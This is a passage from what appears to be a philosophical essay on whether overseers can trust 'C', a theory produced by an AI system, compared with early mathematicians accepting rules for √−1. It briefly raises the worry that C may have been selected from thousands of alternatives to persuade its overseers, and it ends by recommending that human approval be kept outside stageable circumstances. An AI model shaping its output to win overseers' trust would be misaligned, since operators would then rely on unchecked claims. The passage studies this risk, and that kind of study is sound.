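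This reply is persuasive about everything in C that engineers can stage. It also shows that an overseer should not prefer a human theory merely because a human proposed it. If C outperforms rival human theories on tests that nobody designed it to pass, the operator has good reason to use it to decide which networks to examine first.

A critic could answer that mathematicians were never in the position of C's overseer. Nobody searched through thousands of alternatives to find rules for √−1 that would satisfy Bombelli's readers. Mathematicians could also leave a disputed result alone until someone confirmed it by other means, and a mistake would have invalidated only some theorems. For C, nobody can confirm the most important claim that way before an operator relies on it, and a mistake could do harm that later correction would not undo.

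The critic seems right about that claim. The overseer could ask the system for a narrower version of C that covers only circumstances close to those engineers can stage. Operators would then have to keep human approval for actions in any other circumstances.
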